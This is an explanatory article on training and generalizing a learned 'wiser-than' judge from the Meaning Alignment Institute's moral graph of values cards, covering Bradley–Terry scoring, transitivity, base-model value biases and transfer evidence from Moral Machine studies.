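# Generalizing a learned "wiser-than" judge to value comparisons nobody rated

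## What is a "wiser-than" judge, and why extend it past its ratings?

A wiser-than judge is a model trained on human comparisons to pick the wiser of two values in a given situation. The idea is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on what people care about. People can compare only so many values by hand, far too few to cover the situations a widely used AI system encounters. A trained judge would supply the missing comparisons, and developers could train other models to act on the values it ranks highest.

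Suppose a parent tells ChatGPT that a ten-year-old son ignores his homework and sits at the computer all day, and asks how to make him behave. One value that could guide the chatbot's answer is "Inspiring Discipline", which means looking for inspiring examples of discipline, role models, strategies that instil it, and the sense of achievement that disciplined action brings. Another is "Igniting Curiosity", which means looking for moments when a person's eyes light up, signs of real interest, and chances to steer someone towards a passion. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked a sample of Americans about this pair, and they agreed that moving from discipline to curiosity is a gain in wisdom when motivation is the problem.

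Each of the two values is a *values card*: a title, a one-line summary and a short list of things a person attends to when choosing by that value. The list includes only criteria that express something the person cherishes. If you are picking a restaurant in which to reconnect with an old friend, you will check that it is open, and you may also ask whether it allows the intimacy you want, but only the second criterion could go on a card. The list also makes loosely used words more precise. The paper has at least three cards for "honesty": one about matching claims to evidence, one about phrasing things so that the other person cannot misread them, and one about speaking in line with one's inner sense of truth.

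A *context* is a short description of what is morally relevant in a situation, here "When motivation is an issue". A language model writes it from the scenario. An *edge* is an arrow from one card to another, labeled with a context. It records that people found the second card wiser than the first in that context. The *moral graph* is the network of all cards and edges. Each edge applies only in its context, so the edge from discipline to curiosity doesn't show which is wiser for, say, a recruit in basic training.

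### What "wiser" means

Klingefjord and colleagues define "wiser" narrowly. A person considers value A wiser than value B in a context if, having learned to choose by A, they no longer need B there. This can happen either because A clarifies what mattered about B all along, an idea they take from the philosopher Charles Taylor, or because A balances B against other things that matter, an idea they take from the philosopher Ruth Chang. They explain the homework case in the first way, saying that discipline and curiosity are both ways to reach a sense of achievement and that curiosity is more effective.

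Judging one value wiser than another is different from liking it more. Participants found no wiser-than relation between "Igniting Curiosity" and a third parenting value about fostering a healthy family environment. A parent who moves between those two has decided that something else is important, which the authors call a shift in focus, and neither value makes the other unnecessary. So in some pairs neither value is wiser, and a judge that always picks one will be wrong about those pairs, however well it has learned the others.

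The definition needs only a local claim about a person, two values and a context, not an ultimate principle such as maximizing happiness. The claim is about how life goes for someone who has switched from one value to the other. If a parent drops discipline for curiosity and then finds that their son still can't sit through a dull exam, the parent still needs discipline, so by the definition curiosity was not the wiser value for that parent. Checking a verdict directly would require following people who had learned to choose by both values, but the study used a quicker method.

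### How the study collected its votes

The study recruited 500 people through Prolific, a site that supplies survey participants, and matched them to the US population on age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three scenarios: the homework question, a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, or a request to describe the weapons that the January 6 rioters used. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then interviewed each participant until it could write a card they accepted. It asked for personal stories and role models, and when someone offered a slogan, it asked what good thing the slogan was meant to protect. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

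The cards leave out some of what participants meant. One participant began by answering that abortion is murder and ended with a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users to follow their religious beliefs. She accepted it only for fellow Christians, because she thought it wrong to encourage anyone in another faith, but the card's text doesn't include that condition.

For the comparisons, GPT-4 first grouped cards that might be wiser or less wise versions of each other. For each pair, it then answered a fixed series of questions: what both values were really about, what the change clarified about the first, and how each item on the first card looks in light of the second. It used the answers to write a short first-person story. In the discipline story, the narrator forces himself through routines until he is worn out, happens to talk about astronomy with a friend, and then reads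 about it for hours without forcing himself. Each participant saw three such stories, with the cards beside them, and said whether the person had become wiser (yes, no or not sure).

A majority of yes votes made an edge. The resulting graph had 85 distinct values and 100 edges, and the median participant finished the whole process in 15 minutes. *OpenAI x DFT*, an October 2023 report by the Meaning Alignment Institute, the organization behind the study, describes the voting a little differently. It lists four possible answers, including that the second value is merely a parallel concern, and says the team discarded an edge if a substantial minority thought it ran the other way or if the answers were too scattered. It reports that 71 candidate edges had enough votes to consider and that only two of them were discarded for disagreement over direction. The two documents disagree on the count,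 but both describe very little conflict, and the paper found only one small cycle, a loop in which each value is judged wiser than the next.

That is encouraging for anyone who wants to train on these votes, since a model can hardly learn an ordering that people do not share. But three votes from each of 500 people make at most 1,500, or an average of 15 per edge, so the narrower majorities could easily be noise. The voters also judged a story that GPT-4 had written to make the change look like a gain, which may have biased them. A judge given only the two cards and the context would be predicting votes that partly depended on a story it was not given.

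### Why the votes are not enough

A vote in the graph already affects more than the two values it compares. To find the best value in a context, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, the method Google devised to rank web pages by the links between them. If one participant finds A wiser than B, and another finds D wiser than A, the first vote also adds some weight to D. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to asking everyone for a referral to the best person they know and then following the referrals. In the abortion scenario, "Informed Autonomy", the value most common among participants who had had or considered an abortion, rose in the PageRank ordering as more edges came in, but fell slightly in a plain count of votes.

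PageRank can't rank a card that has no edges, though, or rank cards in a context that no edge mentions, and most of the possible pairs among the 85 cards have no edge. The gaps grow with use. As the authors point out, AI systems already face situations that no human has been in, such as talking with hundreds of millions of people at once. It isn't clear what is wise to attend to there. New cards will also keep arriving, from people and perhaps from AI systems, and each will need to be ranked against the others.

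Some evidence suggests that value cards written for one scenario can also apply in others. In one step of the study, participants saw a mix of cards, some written for their scenario and some for the other two, and chose which values were wise to apply in theirs. They chose cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from the other two 38.3% of the time. This result is less surprising because the software had preselected cards close in theme to each participant's own. The result also concerns only whether a value applies, and the ranking of two values could still change between scenarios.

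### From a graph to a trained judge

Developers already train chatbots with something similar to a wiser-than judge, called a *reward model*, which is a neural network that gives a text a numerical score. In the standard method, as *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes it, annotators mark which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer, and the network learns from these choices to approximate human preferences. Developers then train a chatbot to produce answers with higher scores. A wiser-than judge would learn in the same way from comparisons of values.

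*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes two forms the judge could take. A pointwise model scores each item alone, and a pairwise model takes two items and picks the better. For ordinary answers this is largely an engineering choice, but for values it also affects which rankings are possible. A pointwise judge gives every card a number, so it ranks any two cards, including curiosity and the healthy family environment, for which participants found no ranking. A pairwise judge could also answer "neither", but nothing in its design prevents it from preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

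A learned judge's score is called the *proxy score* because it stands in for a better judgment, the *gold score*, that is too expensive to consult every time. Experiments use people or other models in place of that better judgment. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), for example, tracks both scores through training. Its gold score is an average over several reward models, which the experimenters checked against language-model judges. For wisdom, the gold score would be something like the verdict of people who had lived by both values, and no one has a way to measure it.

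An input is *out of distribution* when it is unlike the examples a model was trained on. For a judge trained only on the 2023 votes, nearly any input would be out of distribution unless it concerned an abortion decision, a quarrel over homework or a question about a riot.

Klingefjord and colleagues sketch two ways to use the graph in training. In the first, a developer generates answers to the scenario questions, identifies the context, and looks up the highest-ranked value for it. Annotators or a language model then rate how well each answer adheres to that value. The developer repeats the lookup at every turn, since a user who began by asking for advice may be in distress a few messages later. In the second, the developer trains a reward model on the wisdom ordering itself. The developer generates an answer for every value that applies in a context, pairs the answers up, and marks the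 one expressing the wiser value as preferred.

The two routes differ in how they handle values that nobody compared. On the first, the learned part judges only adherence, and the graph determines which value is wiser, so where the graph has no comparison there is nothing to adhere to. On the second, the model has to learn the ordering itself, and it will return a score even for values and contexts that nobody compared. The second route is therefore closer to a wiser-than judge, although it compares answers and the judge compares cards. An answer can score well for its fluency as well as for the wisdom of the value behind it. The paper leaves both routes open and says "more work is required" to evaluate them.

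*Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, an earlier plan published by the Meaning Alignment Institute in August 2023, uses three functions. The first finds the part of the graph that is morally similar to a new prompt, the second selects the wisest values in that part, and the third estimates how well an answer carries them out. The plan treats only the second as hard. If Alice finds Betty's value wiser than her own, and Betty finds Carla's wiser still, the second function has to settle whether Alice's vote counts for Carla. The plan adds an adjustable setting for how far up this "wisdom gradient" to go. The institute hoped to find a level at which the model is wiser than most participants would have voted for but still recognizably theirs. It expected the first function to be easy, because it suspected that existing models judge moral similarity well and that a small amount of human data would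 confirm this. But in this design, the first function is the only one that extends the values to new situations. If it matches a new prompt to the wrong part of the graph, the values it retrieves may be widely endorsed but irrelevant to the prompt.

### Letting AI systems add edges

The most ambitious use of the idea comes from Klingefjord and colleagues, who hope that a superintelligent system could extend the graph on its own, proposing new values and edges while people check the reasoning behind each step. Where people cannot keep up, weaker AI systems that people can evaluate would do the checking. They argue that the edges reflect a theory of how humans learn morally, that an AI system could learn in the same way, and that participants have shown they can assess a claimed gain in wisdom even when it lies outside their own experience.

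The evidence for the last step is weaker than it looks. Participants assessed stories about values that other participants had articulated, so none of them judged a value beyond human reach. The paper also relies on the claim that participants endorsed values others ranked above theirs, but it describes the 89% figure behind this claim in two ways. In the main text, 89% of participants agreed that their own value had ended up in a fair position, after seeing one neighbour voted wiser than it and one voted less wise. In an appendix, the same figure is the share who endorsed the winning value over their own. Participants could accept their value's position as fair without coming to share the winner's view.

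The Meaning Alignment Institute was more guarded in its 2023 report, which lists three conditions for the scheme to work. The AI system must not be able to produce good-sounding moral reasoning for arbitrary changes, people must still be able to check the reasoning, and a long series of individually sound steps must not lead to a biased or bizarre graph. The study tested none of these conditions at the level of a superintelligence. A wiser-than judge would most likely do the checking in this loop, because an AI system could propose edges far faster than people could read stories.

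### A different target: imitating public deliberation

A few months earlier, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, had proposed another way to apply limited human judgment to more questions. *사회적가치도입을위한제안* (Leike, 2023), the Korean version of an English essay on importing society's values into AI, starts from mini-publics, which are small, randomly chosen groups of citizens who study a question, debate it and reach a decision. A reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, but AI systems raise millions of questions about values.

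Leike's plan is to collect questions on which a chatbot's behaviour is contested, pay people of varied backgrounds to deliberate on them with AI assistants handling the research, and record everything. A language model is then fine-tuned to imitate each participant, given a page or two about that person's life and convictions. For a new question, many copies of the model with different backgrounds debate, and the outcome is aggregated. Leike estimated that a dollar would buy dozens of hours of simulated deliberation. He imagined a button beside each ChatGPT answer that would let a user object and start such a debate.

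He expected the imitation to get worse out of distribution and for niche opinions. His remedy was to keep comparing some simulated results with real people's deliberations, which works only if the simulated backgrounds belong to real people who can be asked. He cared most about whether the simulated group reaches the decision a real one would, which is also the most expensive thing to measure.

Leike's simulator and a wiser-than judge both generalize from recorded human judgment to questions people haven't been asked. The simulator should reproduce what people today would decide. If their values change, someone has to record new deliberations, and Leike accepts that moral progress then moves at human speed. A wiser-than judge should instead learn the direction in which values improve, and could in principle follow it further than its raters have. That makes it more useful if it works, but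 much harder to check, because no real mini-public's decision can settle whether it was right.

### What exists so far

The model closest to these plans is the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, a 2024 version of Meta's small open model Llama 3.1 8B. The developers collected and generated harmful, heavy and exploratory questions, used a chain of prompts to work out what deserves attention in each situation, and generated answers from that reasoning. They then trained the model on this material, partly with direct preference optimization, a method that uses preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The model tags passages of its answers with the value behind them. It doesn't test a wiser-than judge, because it doesn't compare two values, its conversations are synthetic, and it has no accompanying paper.

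Its backers had planned more work. In the funding request *Wise AI*, Klingefjord promised an open model, a dataset and an academic paper within about six months, and warned that a moral graph might have to be bigger than expected before it improved on existing methods. An undated project list from the Meaning Alignment Institute includes a study, marked as not funded, of whether a weaker AI system can understand and endorse new moral values that a stronger one justifies, which is close to the checking role described above. In December 2025, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) still described the wider family of approaches that give values an explicit structure as "mostly theoretical" with few implementations.

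As of December 2026 there appears to be no published test of a wiser-than judge, though related work tests other things. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) applies a transitivity test, which checks whether a model that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. A judge could pass that test with the whole order reversed. *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* (2026) examines decisions over time, and whether a model revises its advice when the facts change but keeps it when a user merely insists. The available experiments on how a learned judge behaves beyond its ratings come from reward models trained on other kinds of preference, mostly for one chatbot answer over another. A first direct test of a wiser-than judge would need no new votes. The institute released the data from its graph in 2023, and a researcher could train a judge on some of the 100 edges, hide the rest,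 and count how many of the hidden ones it gets right.

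## How does the judge decide a pair that nobody rated?

Nearly all pairs of values in the moral graph have no edge between them. Its 85 values form 85 × 84 / 2 = 3,570 unordered pairs, so 100 edges cover at most 2.8% of them. Coverage is even lower when contexts are counted, because each edge applies only in its own context. Klingefjord and colleagues show winning values for two contexts in each of their three scenarios. If those are the only six contexts, there are 21,420 combinations of pair and context, and the edges cover less than half a percent of them.

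There are also too few edges to connect the cards. Linking 85 cards into one network takes at least 84 edges in the same context. If the 100 edges were split evenly across six contexts, each would have about 17, enough to link at most 18 cards.

A trained judge returns a verdict on any pair, even one that nobody rated. If a chain of human comparisons connects the two cards, the judge uses that chain. Otherwise, its verdict depends on how the base model, the pretrained language model the judge is built on, represents the text of the cards.

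### Chaining rated pairs together

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each item a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, write it with a score that depends on the context as well as the item, which is what values cards need:

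P(B is wiser than A in context c) = σ(s(B, c) − s(A, c)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make this loss as small as possible, summing over all votes:

loss = − Σ log σ(s(winner, c) − s(loser, c))

The lower the probability the model gave a vote, the more that vote adds to the loss.

Suppose that in some context 80% of voters find B wiser than A, and 70% find C wiser than B. The scores that minimize the loss reproduce both percentages, so B scores ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, above A, and C scores ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, above B. Nobody compared C with A, but the gaps add up to about 2.2, so the model predicts that about 90% of voters would find C wiser than A. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) gives the general formula by which, under Bradley–Terry,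 any two of the three probabilities determine the third.

With 15 votes behind each edge, the study's average, sampling error alone gives that 90% prediction a 95% range of roughly 64% to 98%. Bias also adds up along the chain. If GPT-4's favourable stories inflated each of the two gaps by 0.5, the prediction without that bias would be about 77%.

If we add a value D that has no edges, its score appears nowhere in the loss, so it can be any number without changing the fit. D could therefore rank as the wisest card in the graph or the least wise. Likewise, if no vote links a group of cards to the others, every score in the group can rise by 10 without changing the loss.

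The judge's decisions also depend on whether the developer trains it on the votes or on the finished edges. An edge records only that a majority said yes, so training on edges treats every majority as unanimous. A 55% majority then counts as much as a 95% one, and the loss keeps falling as the score gaps grow without limit.

Pukdee and colleagues use "connectivity" to measure how well a set of comparisons determines the ranking of the test pairs. In their simulations, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, though high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. They then trained four reward models on 10,000 pairs each and tested them on the same general-purpose questions. Two models trained on mostly safety-related pairs had low connectivity to the test questions and ranked 74% to 75% of the test pairs correctly. A third had smaller gaps between its scores but much higher connectivity,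 and reached 78%. These were ordinary preferences between chatbot answers, but the same problem applies to values. More votes on pairs that people have already compared would do little to help the judge rank cards that have no votes.

### Where a single score goes wrong

The 90% prediction also assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which the Bradley–Terry model satisfies, as *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) explains. If C beats B and B beats A, C must beat A by at least the larger of the two margins.

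The study's definition of "wiser" doesn't guarantee that the relation is transitive. A parent may stop needing discipline because curiosity serves the same purpose, and later stop needing curiosity because of some third value. Without curiosity, the parent may need discipline again. Each change was a gain in wisdom, but the third value is not wiser than discipline. This problem doesn't arise if each new value preserves everything that mattered about the previous one. The same review warns that choices can be systematically intransitive when items have several aspects and different aspects decide different comparisons. That could easily happen here, since one value can be wiser than another either by clarifying it or by balancing it against something else.

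Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they assume some transitivity. They say it seems to hold for at least one step and that "more research is needed". Their evidence is that most participants found their own value's position in the graph fair. But testing transitivity requires comparing the values on either side of that value with each other, which nobody had to do.

The graph had only one small cycle, but this is weak evidence too. If the 100 edges form a single network, 84 of them are needed to connect the cards, and only the other 16 close a loop in which a cycle could appear. The team also left out about 4% of cases because it could not resolve a conflict between values, and it ignored the edges of the one cycle when computing the rankings. The team expects more cycles on questions that are really about who wins and who loses power.

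A larger dataset does show cycles. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows that a single score can fit the votes exactly if and only if their log odds sum to zero around every loop. The paper tests this condition on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. The data have 43 independent loops and about 200 votes per pair. Cyclic patterns made up 4.2% of the variation, compared with the 2.5% that sampling noise would produce on average. The excess is statistically significant but small, and it makes a single score only very slightly less accurate. Xing also points out that pooling votes from different prompts and people can create such patterns. This should affect the moral graph less because each of its edges has a context. Psychologists have also reported cycles in individual people's choices, though they dispute how common these are (*Modeling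 cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, 2024).

Even when the majorities contain no cycle, a single score can get a rated pair wrong. In an example adapted from Xing, 60% of voters find A wiser than B, 60% find A wiser than C, and 88% find B wiser than C. A wins both of its comparisons, but the best-fitting scores rank B highest because B's large win over C outweighs A's two narrow wins. Xing attributes this to voters noticing some differences more easily than others. A narrow result can mean that two items are close, or that one is much better in a way that is hard to see, and more votes of the same kind can't distinguish these cases. This is a serious worry for wisdom because the advantage of a wiser value may be subtle.

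### Ties, changes of subject and "no" votes

Participants left "Igniting Curiosity" and "Fostering a healthy family environment" unranked. A single-score judge could represent this by giving both cards equal scores, and so a probability of 50%. But this approach fails for three cards if the family card is also unranked against "Inspiring Discipline". The family card's score would then have to equal the scores of both other cards, but those scores must differ because participants found curiosity wiser than discipline.

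The finished graph doesn't record why a pair has no edge. Perhaps nobody saw the pair, too few people voted, or voters found neither value wiser. A judge trained only on edges treats these cases alike, so it will rank one value above the other even when voters found neither wiser.

The raw votes keep more of this information, but a "no" vote is ambiguous. Someone who answers "no" to a story about moving from A to B may think that A is wiser, that the two values are equally wise, or that the person in the story merely changed the subject. The Bradley–Terry loss accepts only a winner and a loser, so the simplest coding counts every "no" as a vote for A. If 80% say yes and 20% say no, the gap is 1.39. If half of the "no" voters meant that neither value was wiser, the split among voters who thought one value was wiser was 80 to 10, and the gap should be 2.08. A better design would predict three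 outcomes (A wiser, B wiser, neither), but it would need votes that distinguish them.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe one standard justification for the formula, which assumes that each item has one true score and that each voter perceives it with a personal bias. On this account, the minority in a 60–40 split are people whose bias outweighed the true difference. But the study defines "wiser" for a particular person. If 40% of parents would still need discipline after learning to choose by curiosity, they have made no mistake, and no single score describes both groups.

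Finally, the way the study chose its pairs may make Bradley–Terry a poor fit. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model fits whenever the winning and losing items come from independent draws within a context. They warn that it may not fit if, for example, someone produced the winner by editing the loser. GPT-4's pairing of related cards is closer to editing than to independent drawing. When the model doesn't fit, training still finds the closest-fitting scores, giving more weight to pairs that people compared more often. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 6.6 percentage points when the model didn't fit and 2.8 when it did. So GPT-4's choice of pairs could affect the scores even if every voter was right.

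### A score, a pairwise judge or PageRank

The alternatives to a single learned score solve some of these problems.

| | A card with no votes | Cycles | Pairs with no ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score | Scores it from its text | Cannot represent them | Ranks them anyway |
| Pairwise judge | Compares it from its text | Can represent them | Can answer "neither", if trained to |
| PageRank on the graph | Gives it the minimum score, whatever the card says | Still returns a ranking | Ranks them if both have edges |

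In the chain from A to B to C, PageRank gives the same order as Bradley–Terry, with C on top. The two rankings can differ when some cards have more edges than others. A card gains PageRank from every card that points to it, so a card that GPT-4 happened to pair with many weak cards can rank above one that beat a single strong card. Bradley–Terry accounts for the opponent's strength.

For unrated pairs, the main difference between PageRank and the learned judge is that PageRank doesn't use the cards' content. Edelman and colleagues still describe graph algorithms as the way to find a group's wisest values. These algorithms keep every ranking traceable to people's votes, but they can't rank a new card until people have voted on it.

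Like a pairwise judge, the model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) can represent cycles. It gives each answer a list of numbers instead of a single score. In tests on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, it learned cyclic preferences that a Bradley–Terry score could not represent. However, a developer who uses a pairwise judge to find the wisest of 85 values must run up to 3,570 comparisons in each context, and then needs a rule for choosing a winner if the results form a cycle. A pairwise judge also has no more votes to learn from than a scoring model does, and it too must rely on the text when it compares two cards that nobody rated.

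### How the base model fills the gaps

Ordinary reward models have the problem of card D in an extreme form. Sun and colleagues point out that each answer in a typical dataset appears in exactly one comparison, so N answers come with N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each answer would take on the order of N log N comparisons. For 85 values, that means a few hundred comparisons in every context, spread at random over the pairs. Even with enough data, this method could not score an answer added later.

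Sports statisticians solved a similar problem by predicting a new team's strength from facts such as its line-up or its funding. For text, the facts come from an *embedding*, a long list of numbers with which a language model represents a passage. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of those numbers:

s(v, c) = w · φ(v, c)

Here φ(v, c) is the embedding of value v in context c, and w is a list of weights learned from the votes. Card D has a score before anyone votes on it because it has an embedding. If D is a paraphrase of C, the two embeddings will be close and so will the scores.

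In this version the votes determine only the weights, which are applied to embeddings from the base model. A hundred edges can fix the weights in at most 100 independent directions, while the embeddings of modern language models have thousands of dimensions. In the remaining directions the votes have no effect, and the weights depend on where training started and which solutions it favours. Developers often train the whole network, so the embeddings can change too, but the embeddings still start from what the base model learned in pretraining.

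Suppose a new card, "Learning from Elders", is about asking what a grandparent would notice in a situation, and no participant has seen it. One base model might represent it as close to "Inspiring Discipline", because both involve role models, while another might place it near "Fostering a healthy family environment". If the votes favour one of those two cards over the other, judges built on these two models could rank the new card differently, even though they learned from the same votes.

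### Reward models inherit values from their base models

Such differences occur in practice. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models from a public leaderboard, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models. They asked 54 versions of a simple question, half about the best thing ever and half about the worst, and recorded how highly each model scored various one-word answers. They grouped the words using a dictionary that psychologists had validated. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

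On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions, as it should if the scores reflect something like values. The effects were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The ten highest-scoring words included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models. On the positive questions, the Llama-based models also ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher.

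The ten models differ in more than their family. For instance, three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. So the researchers looked directly for the source of the difference and found the same split in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma assign to these words before any reward training, in both the chat and pretrained versions. Across 21 pairings of a Llama with a Gemma chat model, Llama always leaned more towards "Freedom" and Gemma more towards "Love", and the difference mostly grew with model size.

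They then trained reward models on a 3-billion-parameter Llama chat model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, using the same data and settings for both and the Bradley–Terry loss. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 of roughly 9,600 training steps. The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, before the gap had closed. By then the data had pulled the models towards each other, with the Gemma-based model scoring words like "choice" more highly than it had at first, and the Llama-based model doing the same for words like "families".

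To see how much data it would take to remove the gap, the researchers repeated the training with about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset. More data reduced the gap, but overcoming most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. But a judge built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, leaned even further towards communion than Gemma and still differed from the other two at the largest amount of data. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs, though that team used a method designed to preserve the base model's abilities, which may have preserved its leanings too.

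The moral graph has at most 1,500 votes, about a ninth of the size of the smallest dataset in these experiments. With so few votes, the base model's leanings might survive almost untouched. But each vote may do much more to correct them than a typical preference pair from those datasets, because it directly compares the wisdom of two values. The pairs compared chatbot answers on all sorts of topics, and most probably had little to do with freedom or love. One-word answers are also a crude measure, and a judge that reads a full values card might depend less on associations with single words. Christian and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which longer answers showed the same patterns, but nobody has tried this with values cards.

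A base model's leaning toward agency or communion matters most for pairs like curiosity and the family environment. One card is about a person's own passions and the other about relationships, so the choice is roughly between the two. A Llama-based judge might rank curiosity higher and a Gemma-based judge the family environment. On a question where participants had found no winner, users would get different advice depending on which company's model the developer started from.

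### Do the labels point to wisdom, or does the base model define it?

A more hopeful account is that the judge needs few votes because the base model already has a concept of wisdom. Pretraining exposes it to novels, advice columns, scripture and philosophy, so the votes only need to indicate which of its many concepts the developer wants. A hundred edges might be enough for that.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* offers some support. Its method uses no human labels. It starts from a few random labels and searches for a full set that has no contradictions and in which the base model can predict each label from the others. On 2,024 everyday moral claims, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, the resulting labels matched human judgments at least 81% of the time for all four base models tested. Models fine-tuned on these labels did about as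 well as models fine-tuned on human ones. So for ordinary morality, the base model already contains much of what human labels would teach.

The results were much weaker on the task that most resembles a wiser-than judgment, which was choosing the more pleasant of two experiences. Two of the smaller models reached only 60% (guessing would give 50%), and the 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 82%. The method also works only for concepts that are already prominent in the base model. Nobody has shown that "wiser" is prominent in the study's narrow sense, which excludes values that are merely different. Larger models might represent it better, but in Christian and colleagues' comparison the difference between Llama and Gemma also tended to grow with size.

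The opposing account is that the votes decide pairs similar to the rated ones, and the base model's own values decide the rest. Klingefjord and colleagues foresaw a similar problem with asking a model to judge its own answers by a vague word such as "wise". They granted that this could work, but nobody could then know which values the model was applying, or ensure that they were the best ones rather than the average or biased ones in its training data. They built the moral graph to avoid relying on a model's own notion of wisdom. If the opposing account is right, a judge trained on the graph would still rely on that notion for every pair the graph doesn't cover.

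Both accounts can be true of the same judge. A base model has many concepts that would fit the votes reasonably well, including what these participants would call wiser, what sounds like a good therapist, and what GPT-4 tends to write at the end of a story about personal growth. These concepts probably agree on most of the rated pairs, since GPT-4 wrote both the cards and the stories, so 100 edges may not be enough to separate them. If they aren't, the judge will follow whichever concept its base model represents most strongly. This matters only for pairs on which the concepts disagree, because there the base model determines the verdict. Retraining on a second base model is one way to find such pairs.

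## How well do learned judges transfer to new situations and people?

A wiser-than judge will mostly be used on cases that its raters never saw. The context may be new, a value may be worded differently, or the people concerned may be unlike the raters. People could still vote on these cases, so researchers can measure how often the judge's verdicts match the votes. Nobody has done this for wisdom, but researchers have done it for models that judge traffic dilemmas, everyday conduct, political statements and chatbot answers.

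### Values cards that suit more than one scenario

In Klingefjord and colleagues' only result on new situations, participants chose cards written for their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards written for the other two scenarios 38.3% of the time. The cards therefore seem to apply beyond the scenarios they were written for. For example, one criterion from the abortion scenario is about helping a person find people in their life with more wisdom and experience, which could also suit a worn-out parent.

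The software started with the 12 cards that participants had chosen most often when shown them, plus the 12 newest. It ranked all 24 by how close their embeddings were to that of the participant's own value and displayed the top six. A card that made sense in only one scenario was unlikely to appear in another.

Even without this filter, the result wouldn't test a judge, because no model predicted anything and two cards can suit both scenarios yet rank differently in each. Suppose participants choose card A 50% of the time and card B 26% of the time in the homework scenario, and the reverse in the abortion scenario. The average is 38% in both, so by that measure the cards transfer perfectly. But a judge that learned from the homework votes to rank A above B would rank them wrongly in the abortion scenario.

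The paper also includes a sample conversation about a child who refuses to take Ritalin, a topic outside the three scenarios. GPT-4 described the context at each turn, matched it to contexts in the graph, and answered using the cards it found there. The answers are sensible, but a single conversation, with one of the paper's authors playing the parent, can't show how often the matching would pick the wrong card.

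### Predicting votes on traffic dilemmas

The largest collection of moral votes comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. Visitors choose between two outcomes, each of which kills a different group. The groups include 20 types of character, such as a girl, a female doctor or a dog. They may be passengers or pedestrians, and the pedestrians may be crossing legally or illegally.

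Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, gave each person a list of weights on abstract features such as "young" or "doctor". An outcome's value is the weighted sum of its features, and the difference between two values sets the probability of a choice, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Each person's weights come from a distribution shared by the group:

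w_person ~ Normal(w_group, Σ)

Here w_group holds the group's average weights, and Σ describes how much people's weights differ and which weights tend to vary together. This lets the model use one person's answers to improve predictions about another.

The researchers trained the model on each person's first eight answers and tested it on the remaining five. They varied the number of people from 4 to 128. Accuracy rose as they added people, while a version that treated everyone separately did not improve. The paper plots the accuracies without giving exact figures, so its main finding is the comparison between models. This result is encouraging for the moral graph, where each participant cast only three votes on wisdom. Pooling those votes may still reveal a lot about the group, even though three votes reveal little about one person.

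In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) fitted a separate set of weights to each of 1.3 million Moral Machine voters and averaged them into one model. On new dilemmas, the averaged model picked the same winner as a simulated election among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Because the models supplied the votes in that election, these figures measure how little is lost by averaging them, not how well they predict people. The researchers point out that nobody knows what the real voters would choose together on a new dilemma.

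Their other figures are more useful for planning a judge. In a simulation with 20 artificial voters whose true weights were known, their method found the right winner among five options 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% of the time with 100. Real Moral Machine voters supplied about 14 comparisons each. Noothigattu and colleagues also cite a project with a Pittsburgh food charity in which many donors, recipients, volunteers and staff answered up to 100 comparisons about who should receive donated food. Models of these people predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

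The amount of data also affects which kind of model to use. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, trained simple choice models and a neural network on subsets of about 15 million Moral Machine decisions and tested each on a held-out 20%. The simple models did very well with little data and hardly improved with more. The network did badly at first and overtook them only when the dataset was large. The moral graph's 1,500 votes are few by this standard. The comparison is not exact, because a wiser-than judge would start from a pretrained language model and this network was trained from scratch, but it is still a reason to be careful about retraining a whole network on so few votes.

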